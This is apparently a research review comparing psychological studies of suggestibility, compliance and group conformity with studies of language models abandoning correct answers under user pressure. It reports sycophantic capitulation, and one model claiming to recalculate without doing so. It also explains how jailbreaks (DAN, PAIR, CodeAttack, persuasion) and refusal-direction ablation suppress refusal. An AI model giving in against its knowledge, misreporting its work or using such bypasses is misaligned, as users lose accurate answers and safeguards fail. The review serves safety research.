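Evidence from language models supports the prediction that uncertainty increases suggestibility. Huang and Zhang estimated uncertainty before applying any pressure, by asking each moral question 21 times and checking how evenly the verdicts split. When at least 4 of a model's 21 verdicts were in the minority, the opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than when all 21 agreed, and the dispute had an effect about 37 points larger. The effect on Sonnet 5 was 91.7 points on its ten most divided stories, compared with 25.5 overall.

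In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models were more likely to abandon a correct answer if they had hedged when they first gave it.

But certainty protects models less than these differences suggest. In the three models that opinions moved most, the stories on which all 21 verdicts had agreed still accounted for just over half of the total effect. Those stories were the large majority of the 240, so even a small effect on each added up. For Sonnet 5, the effect on them was larger, at 17.5 points. The models may still have been uncertain about some of these stories, because 21 matching answers are compatible with a model giving the other verdict up to 13% of the time.

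Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how hard it is to check the user's claim, which is closer to the cause of models giving in. They used logic puzzles with questions such as which pet the Dane owns. A user insisted on a wrong answer for three turns, and a program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to refute it. Eight models with reasoning switched off ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. Each hard question was paired with an easy one about the same puzzle with the same clues, so the length of the text can't explain the difference.

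Yang and colleagues then separated the hard puzzles each model could reliably solve before a user pushed an answer from those it couldn't. Models gave in 3.5% of the time on the puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of the time on the ones they couldn't. Most of the changes that a simple flip rate would count as caving came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle and followed a user who claimed to have the answer. With maximum reasoning, the two models retested solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

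This is strong evidence that uncertainty moderates how readily models give in. It also suggests a remedy that people under interrogation don't have, because a model can often work the answer out again during the conversation. The remedy only works when the answer can be checked. When users pushed a personal choice, the same eight models endorsed it in 77.0% of conversations, and reasoning reduced this rate in one of the two retested models but not the other. Moral judgements also can't be checked like the answer to a puzzle, which may explain why Sonnet 5 gave up moral judgements on which it had been perfectly consistent.

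Models differed widely on contested policies, where no fact could settle the matter but developers had trained them to stay neutral. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%. These results are more relevant to jailbreaks than the puzzle results are, because staying neutral is more like refusing a request than sticking to a fact is. They suggest that a model's record on checkable questions is a poor guide to how well its trained rules will hold.

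### What in the message moves the answer

Tran separated the two parts of a typical pushback message, the criticism and the suggested answer. The experiments used small open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so their numbers aren't estimates for current frontier systems. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-ups.

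| Follow-up from the user | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Says it is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer, without criticism | 57 | 10 |
| States the correct answer, with criticism | 65 | 15 |
| States a false answer, without criticism | 1 | 77 |
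| States a false answer, with criticism | 0 | 30 |

The model corrected most of its errors when given the right answer, and adding criticism made little difference. It seemed to abandon some correct answers when given both criticism and the right answer, but at least 80% of these cases were scoring artefacts. Asking the question again corrected no errors. A challenge that contained no new information did more harm than good, because the model abandoned 60% of its correct answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones.

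The table gives little evidence that the model made these repairs because it could tell true claims from false ones. Without criticism, it switched to a correct answer on 70% of the questions it had got wrong, but it gave up its correct answer almost as often (65%) when the claim was false. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that an assertion with no speaker accounts for most of the effect in tests of conformity.

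The errors were also hard to repair. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn repaired 2 of the 81, and starting a new chat repaired none. Allowing the model to abstain also repaired none, and the model then declined to answer 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Two preregistered follow-ups on further questions and models gave similar results, and every observed repair rate was below 15% unless the user supplied an answer. A later check could not rule out a rate slightly above 15% for one kind of empty prompt.

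A psychologist would want to know whether the model accepted the new answer or merely repeated it. Tran tried to track the model's confidence in four ways:

- the confidence it stated;
- the probability it assigned to the words of its answer;
- the probability it gave to the answer being true when asked;
- a classifier that read its internal activations.

These measures gave conflicting results for the same conversations. When the user simply asked again, stated confidence fell by 0.10, while the probability of the answer's words rose by 0.14 and the classifier's score rose by 0.15. The judgement of truth hardly changed. This exact pattern was specific to Qwen2.5-7B, but the measures also conflicted in the other models. A researcher's conclusion about acceptance could therefore depend heavily on which measure they treated as the model's "belief".

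Arguments can also change models' answers without overt social pressure. Nikeghbal and colleagues had models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. The most stable of the seven models gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, and the least stable gave up 97.3%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised this rate in every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Because the experiment did not test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers, a high rate could mean that a model is gullible or that it is open to argument in general.

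One of their side results is relevant to jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write an argument for a wrong answer 41.3% of the time, more than any other model, but was also the easiest to talk out of a correct answer. GPT-5.1 almost never refused and was much harder to persuade. A model that often refuses requests can therefore still be easy to persuade, although these requests were for false arguments rather than dangerous content.

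In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal and colleagues attribute most of the variation in flips to which model is being challenged. Yang and colleagues found that the task mattered far more than the model. These results are compatible because the share of variation each factor explains depends on which models and tasks a study includes. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared models of very different strength on one exam, while Yang and colleagues compared strong recent models on tasks ranging from basic facts to life choices.

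Yang and colleagues also found that the style of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Huang and Zhang found that wording changed how the models ranked, but they also found close agreement within the opinion family. All 13 of Yang and colleagues' conditions belong to that family, because each pushed a specific answer. Small models may be more sensitive to style. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tried twelve alternative pressure scripts on three of them, and on average these produced 13 to 29 points less capitulation than the standard script. Each estimate rests on fewer than 40 questions, but a benchmark that used only the standard script would have made these models look much less resistant.

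### Telling a correction from a capitulation

The human Shift score can't separate giving in from honest re-checking, so Huang and Zhang used a second set of questions with known answers. The model follows two counters through many rounds of simple arithmetic and answers whether one ends above or below a threshold. The researchers replayed conversations containing correct and wrong answers, and compared how often pressure made the model abandon each kind.

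Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to pressure by checking its work. It gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51.1 points after an opposing opinion and 65.2 points after a mild dispute. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed fresh calculation, compared with 70–91% under four of the six civil lines. The great majority of the recalculations under those four lines reached the correct side.

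When the user gave an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually without showing any work. In one conversation, it had correctly said that the counter would end below 93.5. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculation and reported a final value of 94, when the true value was 87. The pattern reversed when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Haiku 4.5 then gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 17.5 points.

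Tran's empty challenges mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones, whereas similar challenges led Sonnet 4.6 to correct wrong answers. Differences in model strength probably explain some of this. The tasks also differ. A model can redo arithmetic step by step but has no comparable way to work out a trivia answer it doesn't know.

Huang and Zhang tested whether a model holds its position better when it has given reasons for it, by planting text in the model's earlier turn. On the moral stories, adding a rationale that the model had written reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average, compared with a bare verdict. The reduction was 6.3 points in the five models that had moved enough to leave room for improvement. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, gave much of the same protection. The content of the reasons seems to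 have mattered less than the presence of a long, confident passage, as one would expect if the model is largely continuing the text in front of it.

The planted text had a larger effect when no one was pressuring the model. Huang and Zhang planted verdicts that the model rarely gave by itself, which a fresh answer would have contradicted 79% of the time. When the bare verdict was already in the conversation, the model contradicted it only about half as often, and adding a rationale lowered the rate further. A study without a matched control could mistake this general tendency to stick with an existing verdict for resistance to pressure.

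In the arithmetic task, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned correct answers less often under pressure when the conversation included a full, correct derivation. Pressure then raised the abandonment rate by only 4–6 percentage points over the control, compared with 17–32 points when the conversation held just the value and verdict. But a derivation with one planted error also made the model less likely to correct the resulting wrong answer, by 29 and 41 points under the two disputes tested, compared with a bare wrong value. The model still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, while abandoning the sound one in only 6% and 4%. These figures come from 19 problems and one model, and the benefit of the correct derivation was too uncertain to confirm on new problems.

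## Compliance scales, and going along without believing

The suggestibility scale does not distinguish a person who believes a suggested detail from one who knows it is wrong but says yes to avoid an argument. In 1989 Gudjonsson published a separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, to measure how readily people knowingly go along with others. The same ambiguity arises when a model drops a correct answer or when a jailbreak gets it to carry out a request it would normally refuse.

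### What the compliance scale measures

The scale has 20 statements, which people mark as true or false of themselves. Gudjonsson and colleagues quote his definition of compliance as a tendency to go along with "propositions, requests or instructions, for some immediate instrumental gain". The gain is usually social, such as pleasing somebody or avoiding a confrontation. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale* reports that, in the original analysis, ten statements grouped together as difficulty with pressure and conflict, and another five as eagerness to please.

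Adults who answered the questionnaire twice, one to three months apart, got similar scores (a correlation of 0.88), whereas Shift scores usually vary a lot between tests. This is probably partly because the questionnaire covers how people usually behave, while Shift records what they did in one short interview.

Compliance overlaps with suggestibility. In a study of people referred by courts, both loaded heavily on the same factor, which was largely separate from intelligence and from acquiescence, the habit of saying yes whatever the question. In the first 119 adults, compliance correlated more strongly with Shift than with Yield 1, as the theory predicts, because Shift is meant to measure how people react to pressure. But 454 Italian children showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.50 for Yield 1 and 0.17 for Shift. Gudjonsson and colleagues point out that some people shift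 by withdrawing suggestions they had accepted, which would weaken the link with Shift. Adults do this too, so it doesn't explain why the two groups differ.

Children who explained why a suggestion was wrong, or just said no, tended to have lower compliance scores. Answering "I don't know" was much less closely related to compliance, perhaps because it avoids the suggestion without contradicting the interviewer. Compliance was only weakly related to how many suggested details the children included when they recalled the story a week later (0.12), which fits the idea that compliant people go along with a suggestion without coming to believe it.

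These correlations are some of the best evidence that the questionnaire predicts behaviour, because an examiner observes yielding and shifting directly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above about 0.20, while people's stated intentions about a specific behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. In adults, the compliance scale correlates with Yield 1 at 0.40 and with Shift at 0.53, close to the figure for stated intentions. The scale's statements are about giving in to other people, which the interview also tests.

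The evidence on false confessions is less direct. Gudjonsson developed the scale mainly to identify people at risk of confessing falsely, and later studies linked scores on it to peer pressure and to taking the blame for things people hadn't done. But American special operations personnel scored higher on compliance and Shift, though not on Yield 1, after researchers put them through stressful mock interrogations. A high score after a real interrogation may therefore be partly a result of the interrogation.

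### Giving a questionnaire to a model

Nobody appears to have published results from giving a language model the compliance scale itself. Studies with other questionnaires suggest that a model would answer it consistently but the score would be hard to interpret.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers produced five scales with alphas of at least 0.93, compared with 0.71 for the original compliance scale in people. One scale measures deference, which here means staying within the request and withholding judgement. Another measures guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests.

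This consistency held only within one format. Contreras also tested the same tendencies with short scenarios that had four possible responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the statements (an average correlation of −0.07). An alpha of 0.93 therefore shows that a model describes itself in much the same way across similar statements, but not that it has a stable tendency behind the description.

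Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, meaning that people and models with the same level of a trait answer an item in the same way. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which human personality questionnaires failed this kind of test, as does Contreras. Models' answers didn't form the groups that human answers do, and models often agreed with statements whatever their content. This tendency to agree, called acquiescence, is a particular problem for a true/false questionnaire about compliance. The court study found that acquiescence and compliance were largely separate in people, but nobody has shown this for models.

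The wording can also be unclear. The Italian researchers had to add examples to one statement so that children would understand "people in authority". For a model, the phrase could mean the user, the business running the chatbot or the company that trained the model. The model might also answer as a typical person would, because people wrote most of the text it learned from. Contreras avoided this difficulty by writing statements specifically for models, so testing whether the answers predict behaviour is more informative.

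### Does what a model reports predict what it does?

The models' self-descriptions mostly did not predict their behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Across the five scales, the self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at 0.09 on average. The correlation for deference was −0.10, but the raters were too inconsistent about deference for this to mean much. They were more consistent about guardedness, and they mostly agreed with AI judges about which models were guarded (0.63). Self-reported guardedness still correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters found it much more guarded.

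These prompts put no pressure on the models. Kocielnik and colleagues tested giving in more directly. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific kind of situation, then measured whether the models went along with other people's opinions. The correlation between stated intentions and behavior was 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the same as the human figure for intentions, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations.

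The self-descriptions were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (0.59), but the sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). In Qwen 235B, the behaviour almost reversed (−0.96). The questionnaire seems to have changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because the model's answers were still in its context during the task. A developer who tested a model this way would conclude that its self-reports were trustworthy, and then release it into conversations without the questionnaire.

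These correlations are not directly comparable with the human figures, which compare different people. Each correlation comes from a single model run under about 54 combinations of settings, such as the randomness of its output and the wording of its instructions. It measures whether the settings that make a model *describe* itself as more independent also make it *act* more independently. Contreras compared different models, which is closer to the human design, but included only 25.

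Another approach is to change a model's apparent personality and see whether its behaviour changes too. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told 12 models to be agreeable, then tested whether questionnaire scores or behaviour could reveal which replies came from the agreeable version. Self-reported agreeableness clearly did (regression coefficient 3.95), but the models' tendency to adopt a user's opposing view on a moral dilemma did not (0.03, p = 0.67). Results varied with the wording of the instruction. The effect on behaviour was sometimes detectable but always far smaller than the effect on self-reports.

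Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found a much stronger relationship. They had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first rated how well statements about agreeableness described a character, then played that character while users gave opinions and asked "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, characters rated as more agreeable agreed with users more often, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

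This is an exception, but a limited one. The characters' descriptions included their personality and style of communication, so both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour came from the same description. The test also had no earlier answer for the model to abandon. All nine models agreed less on average when playing a character than when not playing one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% of the time on average in character. Agreeableness scores can rank the characters a model plays, but they don't predict how the ordinary assistant will respond to pressure.

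For now, observing what models do under pressure is better than asking them. *Machine Psychometrics* proposes tests that vary the user's confidence, status and urgency, as well as implied rewards and punishments. These rewards and punishments could roughly correspond to the compliance scale's two motives, since a model might agree more when a user offers praise or threatens to be angry.

*Gotta Catch them all* looked for such motives inside a Gemma 2 model. The researchers used prompts to make it agree out of warmth, in search of approval or to avoid conflict. Its replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only the text identified the motive 57.8% of the time. A second classifier, which read the internal activations, identified it every time. This doesn't establish that the model has motives, because the prompts had described them. When the researchers removed the personas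 and suggested each motive only through the situation, the second classifier still identified it 96.7% of the time. But different situations contain different words, so the classifier could have been recognising the situation.

### Complying or coming to believe

Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted in the "Cardiff Three" murder case, appears to have moved from compliance to something closer to belief. After seven police interviews under relentless pressure, he began to doubt his memory and said "I could have been there". He later falsely admitted to taking part in the stabbing. Gudjonsson and colleagues distinguish this kind of confession, which people come to believe, from the kind they go along with to escape pressure.

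A psychologist can ask a person again later, in private, to find out whether they believed the suggestion or only went along with it. This does not work with a model, because a new conversation removes the suggestion and the old one still contains the pressure. Researchers therefore check the model's answers before applying pressure, or examine its internal activations while it is under pressure.

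*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes the first approach. It defines strict sycophancy as agreeing with a claim the model knows to be false, and keeps only facts the model had judged correctly, because agreement could otherwise reflect ignorance. *BrokenMath* (2025) uses a different check. A model that tries to prove a false theorem might sincerely think it is true, so the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, so it evidently had no firm commitment to the false statements. But a model that will argue for either side on request may have no firm commitment to the true statements either, in which case it is not hiding a private belief.

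Zhang and Chen offer the most explicit theory of how a model can know the right answer and still give the wrong one. In their signal-competition account, social pressure pushes towards a false answer while the model's knowledge resists it. They measure both with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If *L* is the logit, the two signals are

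$$S = L(\text{false} \mid \text{pressure}) - L(\text{false} \mid \text{neutral})$$

$$I = L(\text{true} \mid \text{neutral}) - L(\text{false} \mid \text{neutral})$$

*S* is how much the pressure raises the false answer's score, and *I* is the true answer's lead without pressure. The theory predicts the model gives in when *S* is greater than *I*. Suppose the true answer starts at 12 and the false one at 9, so *I* is 3. If pressure raises the false answer to 13, *S* is 4 and the model gives in.

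The prediction works fairly well. A straight boundary between the two signals correctly separated 73% to 90% of cases in three models. But much of this success is arithmetic. The model picks the false answer when its score under pressure exceeds the true answer's score under pressure. If *D* is the change that pressure makes to the true answer's score, this condition becomes

$$S > I + D$$

When the true answer's score doesn't move, the rule *S* > *I* has to be correct for any choice between those two answers, whatever raised the false answer's score, including mere repetition. So the boundary describes how the scores changed but is not strong evidence that the cause was specifically social.

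Zhang and Chen also found that, under aggressive group pressure, Qwen2.5-7B gave in more than 60% of the time on questions where it had initially been almost certain of the right answer. They conclude that the model retains the knowledge while pressure steers it away from the right answer. The knowledge does remain in the weights, which don't change. But they measured the model's certainty in a conversation without any pressure, so their result doesn't show that the model still registers the right answer as right while it gives the wrong one.

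In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined models under pressure by giving seven of them multiple-choice questions with a user's wrong opinion attached. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models couldn't have answered anyway. The researchers then used the logit lens, which uses the activations at each layer of the network to calculate which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

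In Llama 3.1 8B, neither answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion. Without the opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed later. With it, the model moved towards the user's answer from about layer 16 and never developed a strong preference for the correct one. This fits poorly with the idea that the model works out the correct answer and then suppresses it, because the opinion seems to have stopped that answer from emerging. A person who behaved this way would look more like someone who heard a suggestion before making up their mind than someone who kept their real view to themselves.

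But the logit lens only shows which answer the model favors. A model could represent a statement as false somewhere in its activations without that affecting the scores of the answer letters. For factual questions, then, the evidence doesn't clearly support either compliance or acceptance.

### The argument that jailbreaks are compliance

For harmful requests, researchers have found something that looks more like private disagreement. The argument that jailbreaks are compliance in the psychologist's sense goes as follows:

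1. The model represents the request as harmful.
2. It answers anyway.
3. So it has gone along with the request without accepting it.

The argument only works if recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside the model. An influential result seemed to count against this. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controlled whether it refused. They took the average activation over harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless ones and scaled the result to length 1. If *h* is an activation and *r* this direction, then

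$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

removes whatever part of the activation points along *r*. After this change, models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones. Since the direction came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, it was natural to assume that it represented harmfulness as well. On that view, a jailbreak that suppressed refusal would also suppress the recognition of harm, and premise 1 would be false.

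Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found otherwise by looking at the last token of the user's request and at a later position, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests at the first position, but resembled requests that the model accepted at the second. The model seemed to detect harm first and select a response afterwards.

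To test whether the two signals do different things, they ended harmless prompts by asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is good evidence, because the harmfulness direction made the model answer yes, which is the opposite of a refusal. The second is weaker, because "No" is the right answer for a harmless request but also the kind of word that a push towards refusal would produce. A reader of the researchers' post about the paper asked what refusal meant in this test, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens. If so, the model's judgement of harm could have changed while its answer stayed "No".

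Later work has also found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of impossible or incomplete requests. These directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

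However, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and which direction was added mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30–50% of impossible or incomplete requests. So refusal has several components, although researchers can increase it as if it had only one. This is compatible with the compliance argument, which requires refusal to be separate from the recognition of harm but not to have a single component.

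### Which attacks leave the harm signal in place

Premise 1 holds for only some attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but only some left the harmfulness signal large. Persuasion attacks, which most resemble what one person might say to another, seem to often leave it large. A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

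*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three attacks in more detail. DAN tells the model to play a character without restrictions. PAIR uses a second model to reword the request until a version succeeds, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. The table gives the results for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with a plain harmful request for comparison.

| Prompt | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while writing the answer |
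|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| Character (DAN) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The character attack fits the compliance argument well, because the model represents the request as harmful but the signal that would normally lead to a refusal is missing. The code attack fits badly, because the model represents the prompt much as it would a harmless one. This is closer to deception than to compliance in Gudjonsson's sense, which requires a person to know what they are going along with.

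The rewording attack is harder to classify. It suppresses the harm signal, which suggests that it deceives the model, but the refusal signal is present and the model answers anyway. This also makes it harder to interpret the refusal signal as a decision to refuse. Rewording may sometimes make the request itself milder, in which case the model's reading would be at least partly correct.

The last column can be read as support for the compliance argument. Even when the model missed the harm in the request, a harm signal appeared once it started to write the answer, and it kept writing. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is producing. If so, an attack could begin by deceiving the model and end with the model complying even though it recognises the harm.

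The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers obtained the writing-stage signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it should be high for almost any text about bombs or poisons, including text the model is merely continuing. They also measured the signal for each kind of attack at the token where it was highest, which makes a signal easier to find.

Their attempt to use the signal as a defence is more persuasive. They trained models so that harm and refusal signals would appear together, while reading and while writing. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the signals.

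### Why a harm signal is not yet a disagreement

Even for the character attack, the step from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion can be challenged, because calling the harm signal a private belief assumes a lot about what researchers can read from activations. Zhao and colleagues define "belief" by whether an activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless group, so by their definition a model has a belief about harm whenever the two groups are distinguishable.

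A model's behaviour can also depend little on a signal that is readable inside it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, adding the internal pattern for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour, but removing it from an approval-seeking run changed the model's output by less than 7%. The pattern was enough to cause the behaviour, but the model depended little on it. Tran's four measures of confidence raise a similar doubt, since they gave conflicting results for the same answers.

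The evidence for the harmfulness signal is stronger than for most such signals, because adding it changes both what the model says about a request and whether it refuses. The signal also remained largely unchanged when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests. This suggests that the retrained models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but that the distinction no longer controls what they do.

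But a model can recognize that a prompt is harmful without disagreeing with the reason it was given for answering. A request can be harmful in general and still deserve an answer, as when a nurse asks which dose of a drug would be fatal. Zhao and colleagues asked their models whether a prompt *could* cause harm, not whether the model should refuse it. Many jailbreaks don't hide the harm but give a reason for answering anyway, for example that the user is a safety researcher. A model that "accepted" this reason would have a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, the same pattern that is used in the compliance argument as evidence of going along without accepting.

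To tell the two apart, researchers would need to find an internal signal for whether the model should answer, separate from its signals for harm and refusal, and check whether it still indicates refusing while the model complies. They would also need an equivalent of the "instrumental gain" in Gudjonsson's definition. A person who complies gets something from it, such as the end of an argument. Training may have rewarded a model for agreeable replies, but the model isn't known to gain anything comparable when it gives in to a user.

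## Conformity to a group

A group can change a person's answer without criticising it or asking leading questions. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who seated seven to nine male students in a room and asked them to call out which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reports that people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the experiment, all but one of the students worked for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end, heard most of them answer before his turn.

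The 123 real subjects went along with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did nearly every time. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, more than four in ten conformed on at least four of the 12 rounds. Later studies found similar or slightly lower rates. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a review of 44 close replications that found an average of 25%. Franzen and Mader's own replication in Switzerland found 33%, or 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

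Asch also varied the size of the group. One opponent had almost no effect, with subjects making errors 3.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three. Larger groups added little, and the rate with 15 opponents was 31.2%.

A single ally mattered much more than extra opponents. When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. In one version, errors dropped to 9% even though the dissenter chose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's choice. Much of the group's influence seems to have come from its unanimity. But if an ally joined the majority after six rounds, subjects soon conformed about as often as people who had never had an ally.

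### Two reasons to go along

Some of Asch's subjects quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others suspected that the group was mistaken but went along anyway. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) named these two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say "as evidence about reality", while normative influence leads them to do what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule.

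To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students and varied how exposed they were to the group. Each student met a wrong majority 24 times. Those who sat facing the others averaged 7.1 errors in the group's direction. Those who sat behind partitions, and saw the others' supposed answers only as lights, averaged 5.9. Another set also sat behind partitions but heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.5 errors, even though copying a mistake hurt their group's chances, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

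Belonging to a group with a shared goal doubled conformity, which is good evidence of normative influence. But most of the effect in Asch's original set-up remained when students answered anonymously behind partitions, although some hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous. Franzen and Mader also found no convincing link between conformity and a need for social approval. In people too, much of what looks like fitting in may come from treating the group's answers as evidence.

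The two kinds of influence predict different results for a language model:

| Change to the test | If the model treats the group's answer as evidence | If the model acts to fit in |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer but remove the people | Much of the effect remains | The effect disappears |
| Make the model's vote public | No change | Conformity rises |
| Say that the others know more | Conformity rises | Little change |
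| Make the group's answer clearly wrong | The effect mostly disappears | Some of the effect remains |

Informational influence doesn't require another person. Deutsch and Gerard give the example of someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees. The first row isn't conclusive, however, because a model that merely continues the text in front of it would also keep responding after the people were gone.

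### Removing the speaker

Hu and Qu ran a test of this kind when they inserted wrong answers without attributing them to a speaker. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions from seven datasets that cover science, common misconceptions and logical reasoning. The inserted text promoted the wrong option that the model had initially rated most likely among the wrong ones. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling couldn't have caused any of the changes.

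| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully" | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines saying "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same claim from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same claim from named people, in a conversational style | 66.8% |
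| The same claim from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The same claim in a "corrupted log" | 67.7% |
| The same claim in a "retrieved reference" | 80.4% |

Most of the effect remained when no people were involved. A reference swayed the models as much as a panel of professors did, and a corrupted log swayed them as much as a group of named people. These results add to the case against a social explanation, since a wish to fit in can't easily explain why a model would follow a reference or a log.

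Hu and Qu suggest that models treat repeated answers as evidence, which would make the effect informational. Some of their results fit this explanation. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, bare assertions overturned 97.0% of correct answers, and describing the same lines as an "unrelated random string" reduced this to 52.0%. But a random string is not evidence, so it should have had almost no effect. In another experiment with the same two models, one unattributed line was more persuasive (91.6%) than six copies of it (74.7%) or a single named speaker (51.3%). Anyone weighing evidence would seem to have little reason to trust an anonymous sentence more than a named person. At least part of the effect looks like copying a nearby answer rather than judging how well supported it is.

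The control has some weaknesses. All the inserted text was in the user's message, so a model could reasonably infer that the user wanted it to take the text into account. Subtracting 66.5 from 79.4 also doesn't cleanly isolate the influence of experts, because the bare lines had already changed two thirds of the answers, leaving few for experts to change. Experts added 29.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.6 in the smallest Qwen model, so the average of 12.9 describes neither well.

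The result also looks weaker when models answer in their own words instead of choosing an option. In that format, two models abandoned 75.4% of their correct answers after seeing the lines attributed to no speaker, but they abandoned about 49% after a plain request to double-check. The inserted answer added about 26 points, roughly half as much as in the multiple-choice test. Attributing the lines to experts added another 2.1 points.

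A conformity study can't measure how much of its effect is social unless it controls for the effect of repeating an answer. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), which studies AI systems that review content together, uses a matched control with silent peers. This accounts for changes caused by asking the question again, but not for those caused by repeating an answer.

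### Who speaks can still matter

The clearest evidence that models respond to who gives an answer comes from group labels that carry no information about who is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the wrong answers of seven scripted participants, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 4.2% when the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the participants to "Group Green", and 16.4% when it assigned everyone to Group Blue.

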